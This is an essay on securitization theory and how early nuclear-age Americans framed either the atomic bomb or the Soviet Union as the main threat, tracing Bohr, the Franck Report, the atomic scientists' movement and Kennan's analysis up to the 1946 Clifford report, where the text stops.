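# The Bomb or the Soviet Union as the Threat: Competing Framings in the Early Nuclear Age and What They Suggest for AI

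## What securitization means, and the nuclear events from 1944 to 1972

In the years after the Second World War, American leaders and citizens heard two accounts of the danger they faced. One was that the atomic bomb endangered everyone, whoever held it, and the other was that the Soviet Union endangered America and the bomb helped protect it. Both accounts often came from the same government. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had picked to present an American plan for controlling atomic energy, told a United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Lewis-Jones's *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* opens with that line. In September 1946 two of Truman's aides, Clark Clifford and George Elsey, gave him a secret report on relations with Moscow. In it they collected the views of his senior officials,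 listed agreements they believed the Soviet government had broken, and advised him to rely on military strength.

In the weapon-as-threat framing, the bomb endangers everyone. In the rival-as-threat framing, the danger is the other power, and the bomb protects against it. A person can hold both views without contradiction, but they support different policies. A government that fears the weapon has reason to accept limits on its own arsenal, while a government that fears the rival has reason to enlarge it. International relations scholars have a theory of how such claims win or lose an audience, a process they call securitization.

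### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization theory took shape in Copenhagen in the last years of the Cold War. Its standard statement is the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, describe the book's scheme as a five-part sequence. A speaker tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something they value and calls for immediate, extraordinary measures. The valued thing, called the referent object, may be a nation, a people, a way of life or, at the largest scale, humanity. Securitization is the process by which the audience comes to accept that the threat is existential and so justifies measures outside normal politics.

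For example, the mayor of a town that draws its water from a river tells the council that waste from a tannery could kill people within days, and asks for authority to shut the tannery that night without the hearing the law requires. The mayor is the speaker, the waste is the threat, the residents' lives are the referent object, the council is the audience, and closure without a hearing is the extraordinary measure. If the mayor had instead asked for a new filter in next year's budget, the matter would have stayed in ordinary politics. If the council votes no, the mayor has still made a securitizing move, but the attempt has failed because the audience did not accept it.

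These theorists deliberately set aside whether the waste is in fact deadly. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, explain that on this view an issue becomes a security issue through what happens between a speaker and an audience, not because of its objective features. The approach can still apply to real threats. The bomb and Stalin's government could both have been as dangerous as anyone said, and it would still be worth asking why officials built policy on one danger more than on the other. E-International Relations, a publisher of free textbooks, suggests asking of any security claim: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

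Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) dates the rise of "national security" as a political phrase to the years after the Second World War, when older appeals to "national interest" and "necessity" were losing their force. Officials who invoked the new phrase could keep documents secret and claim powers that they would otherwise have had to argue for. Congress put it in the title of the National Security Act of 1947. So Americans who wanted to present the Soviet Union as the threat could use language that was already becoming part of law and institutions, while people who wanted to speak on behalf of mankind had nothing comparable.

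### Threats to more than one state

Securitization theory at first had little room for threats to anything larger than a state. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that the concept of security refers to the state, and that no literature or tradition of security existed in any other terms. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver observed that the theory had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. This was partly because a speaker who claims a threat to the whole system has trouble finding an audience. They thought more was going on above that level than the theory had allowed for. They called this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity.

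Vuori describes how Buzan and Wæver identify a macrosecuritization. The referent object must extend beyond any single nation or region. The claimed threat may affect one sector, such as the military, or nearly all of them, and a wider reach makes a stronger candidate. They also grade cases by how far the relevant audiences accept the claim. Buzan and Wæver proposed four cases: the Cold War, anti-nuclear politics, climate change and the "global war on terror" that followed the attacks of September 2001.

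The Cold War and the campaign against the bomb are on the same list because both rest on universal claims, even though the campaigners saw the Cold War as a large part of what they opposed. Buzan and Wæver distinguish several kinds of universal claim. One kind, found in Marxism and Christianity, is a belief about the best way for all human beings to live. In the Cold War, each camp claimed to defend such a way of life for all peoples. The struggle was broad enough that local conflicts in Asia took on its meaning and governments ranked their other worries below it. Anti-nuclear politics rests instead on the claim that humanity or the planet faces a physical threat. Its best-known emblem is the atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock. *A Timely Prophet?* (Vuori 2010) treats the clock's resettings as a long series of securitizing moves on behalf of the whole world.

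A speaker who named Moscow as the threat could also claim to defend something much larger than the United States, so the contest between the two framings was never simply the nation against humanity. The more important difference was who had to act. A state can meet a national threat alone or with its allies. Anti-nuclear speakers, as Vuori notes, have presented the remedy as a surrender of state sovereignty, which would require governments hostile to each other to act together. Most states also have laws that give officials new powers once a government declares a national emergency, whereas a declaration that humanity is in danger gives nobody any powers.

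Being on the list does not imply success. Vuori describes macrosecuritizations as candidates for the highest priority, which they may never get. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, go further and hold that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose dissertation abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, built a theory of why such attempts fail. Whether Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right depends a good deal on what counts as success, which securitization theory has not fully settled.

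### Words or audiences

The main dispute is whether an official's declaration is enough to make something a security problem, or whether an audience must also accept it. In his 1995 chapter, Wæver argued that saying "security" is itself an act, like placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship. An official who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block the danger, and Wæver wrote that a thing is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". But in the 1998 book he co-wrote, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Balzacq and colleagues report that most later scholars regard these as different claims. Under the second, a declaration is only an attempt to securitize an issue, which the audience can reject.

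A comparison from Indonesia, which Vuori takes from the anthropologist Nils Bubandt, is evidence that the audience and its circumstances affect whether a security message takes hold. During the Cold War the anti-communist message took hold there because people could fit socialism into an existing local way of talking about "bad elements" who worked against the social order. After President Suharto fell, the American message about terrorism also drew on local traditions, but it did not take hold in the same way, even though the United States was if anything more dominant by then. One country is weak evidence for a general rule, but neither the words nor the speaker's power easily explains the difference.

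"The audience" may also be several audiences that disagree. Balzacq and colleagues cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not win over the public, but Parliament agreed and the invasion went ahead. Roe separates moral support, which a public can give or withhold, from the formal mandate that lets a government act. A macrosecuritization has even more audiences, among which Vuori includes allies, other great powers and even the party identified as the threat. An American who said in 1946 that the bomb endangered all mankind had to persuade voters, Congress and Stalin.

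### A yardstick of acceptance

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, found that the 1998 book has more than one test for whether persuasion has occurred. One passage treats emergency action and the breaking of rules as components of a securitization. A page earlier, the book does "not push the demand so high" and requires only that someone argue the existential threat, with enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate. Elsewhere it leaves the decision to the audience. Floyd's charitable reading is that the book describes stages: a speaker makes a move, an issue becomes securitized when the audience accepts the threat, and the securitization succeeds when a government takes extraordinary measures.

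Floyd would replace the scheme. She counts a securitization as successful when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or someone under their instruction then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by that threat. She drops the audience and the requirement that the threat be existential. Mark Salter, whom she criticizes, looks for new executive powers as evidence of success. The choice of test affects which nuclear events count as successful securitizations. Under the loosest wording, a president who argued convincingly that the bomb threatened civilization would have succeeded before any government gave up a weapon. Floyd's test would count a unilateral change in American policy as a success, even if Moscow ignored it.

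The yardstick of acceptance in this reference is its own, and none of these theorists proposed it. It has three steps:

1. People believe the framing. Polls and letters are evidence for the public, and diaries and memoranda for officials.
2. A government adopts the framing as policy. A speech is not enough; there has to be a formal proposal, an order or a budget that follows from it.
3. Rivals accept a costly limit because of the framing. A limit is costly if each side gives up something that it wanted and could have had.

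"Because" is the hardest word in the list to apply. Two governments may sign a treaty to save money or to keep a third country from getting the bomb, and a historian then has to ask whether fear of the weapon made any difference. They may also sign because they have become less afraid of each other. Wæver calls this desecuritization, in which an issue stops being treated as a threat and returns to ordinary bargaining. It can produce the same treaty as a shared fear of the bomb, so a historian cannot tell from the text alone whether the signatories took step 3.

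In the river example, a framing can pass the first step and fail the third. Suppose a second town on the opposite bank has its own tannery, and the two towns compete for employers. Residents of both towns believe that the waste will kill them. One council even adopts a plan to close its tannery if the other does the same and lets inspectors in. The other council suspects a trick to capture its trade and refuses the inspectors, so both tanneries stay open and keep polluting the river.

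Something close to this happened with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Vuori recounts that its advocates spoke mainly of human suffering, and he judges that this lower-level appeal accomplished more than talk of the end of civilization had. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the text, so the framing has passed step 2 in much of the world. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

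Success by this measure is harder to achieve when the bomb is framed as the threat than when the Soviet Union is. A government that sees its rival as the threat can arm and form alliances without the rival's consent, so step 2 gives it most of what it wants. If it sees the weapon as the threat, adopting a policy at home does little about the other side's weapons. This difference comes more from the problem itself than from a bias in the measurement, but it means that a failure at step 3 does not show that people found the warning about the bomb less convincing than the warning about Moscow. Acceptance also does not guarantee a good result. Vuori's example is the war on terror, which won wide acceptance abroad and then led to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

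### Chronology, 1944 to 1972

The events below involve three kinds of policy that are easy to confuse. International control refers to the proposals of 1944 to 1949 to put atomic materials and plants under an international body. Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons. In arms control, rivals keep their weapons but agree to limits meant to make war less likely or less destructive.

| Date | Event |
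|---|---|
| May and August 1944 | The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges Churchill, and then Roosevelt, to approach Moscow about control of the bomb. |
| July and August 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb in New Mexico and drops two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| 28 March 1946 | The State Department publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report on international control. |
| 14 and 19 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission; Andrei Gromyko presents a Soviet proposal five days later. |
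| 30 December 1946 | The commission approves a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. |
| 12 March 1947 | Truman asks Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey in the speech that sets out the Truman Doctrine. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue. |
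| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests its first full-scale thermonuclear device, at Enewetak in the Pacific. |
| 1 March 1954 | Fallout from the American Bravo test at Bikini reaches Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. |
| 31 October 1958 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union open talks in Geneva on a nuclear test ban. |
| October 1962 | The United States and the Soviet Union confront each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. |
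| 5 August 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. |
| 1 July 1968 | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. |
| 17 November 1969 | American and Soviet delegations begin the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki. |
| 26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles in Moscow. |

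## The argument that the bomb itself was the threat

The case against the bomb began inside the secret project that built it. Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the project from the British government when he reached England. He soon began asking what the wartime allies would do once the weapon existed, and he raised the question with Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt that August. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes much of the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. In it, he warned that without an agreement on control, even a great lead would be temporary and might be outweighed by the lasting danger to everyone.

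Bohr wanted the Americans and the British to approach Moscow before the bomb was ready, while the three countries were still allies. He argued that only an exchange of information about industry and military preparations could prevent a secret competition, and that no state would open itself that far without a guarantee of common security in return. He did not propose a scheme of inspection. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he added that a late offer might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

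Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down in September 1944. Their agreement, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected any approach to the rest of the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb.) Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the project's secrets, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

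Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were by then having similar thoughts. On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton told them what the government's advisers had concluded about using the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces to that briefing the committee that the physicist James Franck chaired. Nine days later, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, set out most of the reasoning that the scientists would later take to the public. Smith (1965), in *A peril and a hope*, the standard history of the movement, lists its main points, and they make an argument of three premises and a conclusion:

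1. Other countries will learn to build the bomb, because nobody can keep the science secret.
2. There is no adequate defence against it.
3. Without an agreement, states will race to arm, and the race may end in war.
4. Therefore only international control can make anyone safe.

The scientists made this argument on behalf of their own country as well as mankind. Franck and his colleagues described a danger to "the safety of this country" and to the future of all other nations. They expected the United States to be among the most exposed because its industry was concentrated in a few cities. In 1946 scientists made the case to the public in *One World or None*, a book of short essays. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, ranks it as the movement's greatest educational effort.

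### The secret would not keep

Franck and colleagues considered whether one country could keep the bomb to itself by hiding the science or monopolizing uranium. They wrote that British scientists already knew almost everything except some engineering processes, and that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. After the war, the project's own staff would scatter to universities. Western powers controlled the largest known uranium deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, and it would have been rash to assume it had none. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even.

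In Washington that autumn, the scientists' spokesman repeated the point to congressmen and reporters, telling them that no fundamental scientific secrets were left to protect, according to *Atomic Power* (1945), a report in the Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper. Groves was the main objector, and he usually predicted that the American monopoly would last twenty years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that he based this estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and that few people challenged him because they assumed he knew more than they did.

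The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Soviet spies had helped, so the date does not reliably show how fast outsiders could have repeated the work unaided. But the practical advice, that secrecy would delay others by only a few years, was right. The estimate of how long others would take to catch up was much too short. At the end of the 1950s, the United States had over 12,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union over 1,000, according to *Producing Collapse* (Mian and Pelopidas, 2022).

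### There was no defence

Air defences had worked in the war by wearing down bomber fleets over many raids, but now a single aircraft with an atomic bomb could destroy the centre of a city. Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had worked on radar, called his chapter of *One World or None* "There Is No Defense". In the same book, Edward Condon imagined an enemy who hid bombs in ordinary rooms and filing cabinets and so needed no aircraft. Political leaders quickly agreed that there was no defence. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching materials, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, stated this on 15 November 1945 and said that civilization depended on international control.

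The Franck committee could think of only one other protection, breaking up the cities. It calculated that within ten years an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. If people and factories were spread so thinly that losing any 500 square miles would not cripple the country, such an attack would not be worth making. The committee called the difficulties of dispersal "staggering" and added that dispersal would help only while bombs remained scarce. The scarcity did not last, and by the mid-1950s hydrogen bombs had yields about a thousand times those of the first atomic weapons.

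A more serious objection was that the United States did not need to stop an attack if it could deter one by threatening to retaliate. The Franck Report had anticipated this. It argued that an enemy who feared he would soon be outgunned might strike first, and that America would have trouble hitting back because its aircraft would have to cross a vast country with scattered targets. A Chicago report of November 1944 had compared the situation to two machine gunners in a small room, where whoever fires first survives.

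Later events supported part of this premise. Missiles that flew at about 25,000 kilometres an hour made an attack practically impossible to stop, and Mian and Pelopidas report that the civil defence programmes of both superpowers concluded that they could not save their societies. The committee was also right that a bigger stockpile gives little protection. In 1953 Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth in any deep strategic sense.

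But the scientists underrated retaliation. Submarines and hardened silos later made it very hard for either side to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so striking first would no longer protect the attacker. No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945. Some of that may be luck, and we cannot tell how much from a single history. Even so, a reader in 1946 could have accepted that there was no defence and still reasonably doubted that the only choices were control and destruction.

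### An arms race would follow

Bohr had written in 1944 of "the terrifying prospect of a future competition between nations". The Franck committee expected a nuclear arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and said it would probably lead to war. This danger was a large part of the committee's case against a surprise attack on Japan. It argued that other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning and then proposed to abolish it. The committee suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island instead.

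Few officials denied that a race was likely, but those who opposed international control argued that losing the race was more dangerous than running it. Zaidi and Dafoe classify them as realists, people who judge foreign policy by national power and interest. They feared that any step towards such control would spread the technology and weaken the country's resolve against communism. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that unless the world agreed to an enforceable ban, the United States and its allies must have exclusive supremacy.

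The arms race followed, as the scientists had predicted. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and the total passed 70,000 in the 1980s. There was no nuclear war, but the scientists had said only that war was likely, and a peaceful outcome does not prove that the risk was small. The peace does weaken the movement's frequent claim that the choice had to be settled within a few years.

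### From the premises to international control

If all three premises were true, secrecy, defence and superiority could not keep a country safe. International control could do so only if states were also able to detect cheating and the risk of being cheated were smaller than the risk of an arms race.

The Franck committee sketched two forms of control. In the simpler one, resident inspectors would ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make explosives, which would also have ruled out nuclear power. The other allowed unlimited production but tracked every pound of uranium from the mine onwards, which demanded more trust. The committee insisted on real inspection because no nation could "stake its whole existence" on other nations' signatures. It held that nations wanted an agreement and that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way, though a realist would consider that a serious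 obstacle.

The committee also advised that if control looked unlikely, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for as long as possible, without using or demonstrating it, and widen its lead. So a founding document of the weapon-as-threat framing contained a fallback that would have suited someone who saw the Soviet Union as the threat.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, addressed the problem of trust from within the government. He had told Truman in April 1945 that the bomb might completely destroy modern civilization. But in December 1944 he had advised Roosevelt to tell the Russians nothing without a real concession in return, such as more liberal rule at home, and at Potsdam in July 1945 he asked Truman whether it could be safe to share the bomb with a police state. By September he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson,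 1945), he wrote on 11 September that the problem of the bomb "virtually dominated" American relations with Russia. Without the bomb, he argued, those relations could have improved slowly. He warned that if the Americans kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own.

Stimson cared less about whether the Soviet Union would take four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it would be a willing partner once it had one. He proposed that the United States offer to stop improving and manufacturing bombs if Russia and Britain would do the same. It might also lock away its existing bombs if the three governments agreed that none would use one without the consent of all. He wanted the United States to make the offer directly to Moscow because he thought the Soviet government would not take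 seriously a proposal from a conference of many small nations. He admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that the plan might let the Soviet Union build its first bomb a little sooner.

Stimson's memorandum doesn't fit neatly into either framing. He thought the weapon was the danger, yet he also wrote that "the crux of the problem is Russia", because he saw the Soviet Union as the party that most needed persuading. He was right that a secret Soviet effort might already have begun, but that could be used to argue either that an early offer was urgent or that it was already too late. Washington never made the offer in the form he proposed, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that Stimson was about to retire and could recommend a generous policy at little risk to himself.

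Part of the scientists' conclusion survived in a weaker form. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* connects its founders' "control school" with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957 to promote and safeguard peaceful nuclear power. The agency inspects civilian programmes but has never had custody of the great powers' bombs.

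### What the scientists organized

For two months after Hiroshima, the scientists kept quiet in public at the War Department's request, though they had already formed groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. On 3 October 1945, Congress received the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had written to govern domestic atomic energy. A part-time commission and a full-time administrator, who could be a serving military officer, would have controlled ores, plants, patents and much of nuclear research. Breaking a security rule could bring ten years in prison, or thirty if the offender meant to harm the country.

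The House committee closed its hearings after one day, and protests from the scientists helped to reopen them. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, senior physicists who advised the government, signed a telegram supporting the bill. According to Drueding, this angered the younger staff, who had expected such men to speak for them. By the end of October, delegates from the laboratories had met in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Of the 23 delegates in its Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older. At its height the Federation had about 3,000 members, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Protest Movements*.

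Two other bodies worked alongside it. Chicago scientists started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945 to explain the bomb and argue about policy. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, edited it. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists followed in May 1946. Albert Einstein chaired its small board, and its main job was to raise money for the other groups' educational work, with a target of a million dollars. The committee closed in 1951.

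The lobbying in late 1945 was quick and effective. According to the American Physical Society, the laboratories sent people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Before the end of November, Truman had dropped his support for May–Johnson, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for civilian control. Congress passed it the following summer, after amendments that reflected growing fear of Soviet spying. Drueding counts the act as a victory for the scientists, but the historian Paul Boyer says it created only "the appearance of civilian control".

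Either way, the result was domestic. In Drueding's account, the scientists first fought May–Johnson, then supported McMahon's bill, and only after that turned to international control, which she calls the goal they most wanted and least understood how to pursue. They did see a connection between the domestic bills and international control. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said that a foreign scientist who read May–Johnson would assume the Americans were preparing to bomb his country. But a few dozen scientists in Washington could affect a bill that was going through hearings and votes in Congress, and they had no such access in Moscow.

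In November 1949, after the Soviet test, the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reported that members were still urging the government to drop its take-it-or-leave-it position and revise its offer.

### The bomb, war and the sovereign state

People in the movement agreed that mankind was in danger, but not always about the source of the danger. Some thought it was the bomb itself, so governments could control the materials, the plants and the information and leave most of world politics alone. This was the Franck committee's working proposal, and Bohr's too, though he hoped openness about the atom would spread to other matters.

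Others saw war itself as the danger. In their view, a ban on atomic bombs would not help much if two great powers went to war, since both would know how to build them again. The remedy had to be settling the quarrels that lead to war, or refusing to fight, which pacifist groups such as the War Resisters League had urged long before 1945. The Emergency Committee treated both the bomb and war as threats, asking for "international control of atomic energy, and ultimately, the elimination of war".

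Einstein blamed the sovereign state. He believed treaties would not hold as long as each nation could arm and judge its own cause. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* quotes him in September 1945 saying that the "only salvation for civilization and the human race" was a world government. Four scientists at Oak Ridge tested the idea by writing to 154 leading figures, mainly in America and Britain. They received more than 100 replies, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*, which draws on the archives.

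The Franck committee had distinguished these claims more carefully than many of its successors did. It wrote that the best protection would be an international authority able to prevent all resort to force, but that without one, a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race could still help. A state could accept the agreement without accepting the authority, though it would still have to give up "a certain part" of its sovereign rights.

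Combining the claims weakened the case politically. The title *One World or None* suggests that nothing short of political unity would be enough, and an official who thought world government absurd could also dismiss the proposal for inspectors at uranium mines. The diplomat George Kennan met some of the scientists in 1946 and reported that politically they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". The State Department called Einstein's plan naive. That was a fair objection to a world state, which needed trust from Stalin and Congress when the lack of that trust was what made the bomb so dangerous. Bohr's proposal and the ore ration needed much less trust.

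### Fear as a method

The scientists meant to frighten people, on the theory that mass fear would produce a mass demand for international control. The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, opened a January 1946 article in *Collier's* with "I write this to frighten you." *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) collects many such examples. A Chicago radio programme described an attack after which troops closed the city and let nobody return. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* imagined radioactive mist over New York, with 389,101 people dead or missing. The office manager of the Chicago scientists' group advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science.

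Several people who shared the goal disliked the use of fear to achieve it. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve. The critic Lewis Mumford observed in 1946 that the louder the warnings became, the less anyone heard them. David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1947 that "fear is an unreliable ally".

Boyer's own, harsher criticism is that the campaign probably did most to build support for stockpiling. A person who learns that the bomb can destroy his city, and who also distrusts Moscow, may well want his country to have more bombs than any other. As evidence, Boyer points to public support for the hydrogen bomb in 1950. His argument also has strong support from Rabinowitch, who wrote in the *Bulletin* in January 1951 that the scientists had left Americans "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was without learning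 that negotiation was the best way to escape it.

Mumford feared that people would stop listening, and *Scared stiff* (1986), a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, likewise describes how frightening talks numb an audience. Boyer worries instead that people listened and drew the opposite lesson. Both can be true of different people, but an activist who tried to keep people listening by being more vivid would have made them more likely to draw the opposite lesson.

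It is hard to tell how much of the demand for bombs the scientists caused. As Boyer himself says, fear swept the country after Hiroshima before any campaign began, and Soviet conduct and anti-communism at home also pushed Americans towards arming. His main evidence is that support for new weapons came after the campaign, and that Rabinowitch expressed regret. Reassurance had political effects too. Boyer describes how cheerful official talk of atomic medicine and power muted dissent and drew attention away from the growing stockpile.

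The best reply to the criticism comes from the introduction to the same book, where Boyer says that fear of radioactive fallout, which activist groups again mobilized, played a crucial part in the pressure that led to the 1963 test ban. This time people feared contamination from tests, including American ones. Building more bombs would not keep strontium out of children's milk, but a ban on open-air testing would stop new contamination from the countries that obeyed it. In 1946, the scientists had asked a frightened public to support a remedy that required Soviet consent, while the American government could build more bombs without it.

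## The argument that the Soviet Union was the threat

Many American officials agreed with the scientists that the bomb was terrible but still wanted to keep it. They argued that the Soviet Union was trying to expand and that agreements would not hold it back. They also believed that the United States could stay ahead in atomic weapons, so its bombs would protect Americans and their allies. The case for keeping the bomb depends on all of these claims. A treaty might be safer than keeping the bomb if agreements could bind Moscow. If the American lead was short, the bomb would protect the country for a few years and then leave it facing a rival with atomic weapons of its own.

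### Kennan's explanation of Soviet conduct

Early in 1946 the State Department asked its embassy in Moscow why the Soviet government had become so uncooperative. George Kennan, then in charge of the embassy, replied on 22 February with a telegram of several thousand words. *George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'* (Kennan, 1946) begins with the official Soviet doctrine that capitalist states encircled the country and that no lasting peace with them was possible. Kennan thought the doctrine was plainly false, so he looked for its cause inside Russia.

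Kennan argued that Russian rulers had always known their hold on power was fragile. They feared what would happen if their people learned about the West or foreigners learned about Russia. Marxism gave them a justification for dictatorship and for isolating the country. Kennan wrote that they looked for safety in a long struggle to destroy any rival completely, never in compromise. If he was right, American concessions would not reassure them, because American actions had not caused their hostility.

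He was much less worried about war. He wrote that Soviet leaders avoided unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance, and that the Soviet Union was far weaker than the Western countries combined. He believed the United States could deal with it without a general war, and most of his advice was political. He wanted the government to explain the situation to the public, fix problems at home and offer Europeans a more hopeful picture of the future. Finally, he warned that Americans might become like the people they were opposing.

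Kennan did not mention the atomic bomb. A reader could accept his whole account of Soviet motives and still conclude that economic aid would do more good than a larger stockpile. Other officials made the claim that the bomb protected the country.

### Iran and Turkey

Kennan expected Soviet pressure first in northern Iran and Turkey, and possibly on the Danish island of Bornholm. It had already begun in Iran. British and Soviet troops had occupied the country in 1941, and a treaty required both to leave within six months of the end of the war. The British left by the deadline of 2 March 1946, but the Soviet troops stayed and protected a separatist government in the north-western province of Azerbaijan.

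Iran complained to the United Nations with American support. Stalin withdrew his troops that spring, after Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, agreed to an oil concession that the Iranian parliament later rejected. In June Qavam reached a settlement with the separatists. The Azerbaijani leaders said Moscow had ordered them to settle, according to the American intelligence report *Weekly Summary Excerpt, 14 June 1946, The Azerbaijan Settlement* (1946).

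Records that historians have since read in Moscow and Baku confirm the Soviet role. In July 1945 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered its officials to organize the separatist movement and gave them money and weapons to do it. In May 1946 Stalin wrote to the movement's leader, Jafar Pishevari, that he had withdrawn Soviet troops because keeping them in Iran would have undermined Soviet efforts to get British and American troops out of other countries. He had reason to make the retreat sound clever to a client he was abandoning, but the letter fits Kennan's picture of a government that pushes and then withdraws when the disadvantages grow.

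Turkey was a similar case. In June 1945 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked for two Turkish provinces and for bases on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The Soviet government renewed its demand for a share in defending the straits in August 1946. Truman decided to support Turkey, by force if necessary, and sent warships. The Soviet government dropped the matter that autumn, and in old age Molotov said it was good that they had retreated in time. Soviet troops had left Bornholm in April 1946, six weeks after Kennan's telegram.

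The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that Soviet policy was expansionist. Stalin tried to gain territory and influence on his borders, and he imposed communist governments in Eastern Europe. Historians have not found a Soviet plan from these years to conquer Western Europe.

Some Americans thought officials were mistaking Soviet fear for ambition. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a July 1946 letter to Truman, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace asked how Americans would feel if Russia alone had atomic bombs, along with long-range bombers and bases near the American coast. He repeated his criticism at a public meeting in September, and Truman dismissed him.

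Soviet officials described the United States in much the same way as American officials described the Soviet Union. On 27 September 1946 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, told Moscow that America was seeking world supremacy, citing its bases and military budget as evidence. A year later Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, told foreign communist leaders that the socialist camp was in a bitter contest with American imperialism (*Zhdanov on the International Situation*).

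Wallace's objection to Kennan is weaker than it first seems, because Kennan agreed that the Soviet leaders felt insecure. He and Wallace disagreed about whether the United States could make them feel safer. American restraint would have been a good policy if Wallace was right, but useless if Kennan was. The Iranian and Turkish crises could not settle the question because the United States had tried pressure in both, rather than restraint.

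### Whether agreements would bind Moscow

In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam, Stimson advised going slowly in disclosing anything about the bomb and looking for ways to use the American head start to make Russia freer. He soon gave up this idea, but other officials still doubted that an agreement with Moscow would last.

Truman asked Clark Clifford, his special counsel, for a list of the agreements the Soviet government had broken. Clifford's assistant, George Elsey, persuaded him that the president needed a wider study. In July 1946 Clifford (1946) asked for intelligence estimates of Soviet foreign and military policy, and for an analysis of Soviet broadcasts, before the Paris peace conference opened on the 29th. The report, titled "American Relations With the Soviet Union" (Truman Library, *Clifford, Clark M. Papers*), went to Truman on 24 September, four days after he dismissed Wallace.

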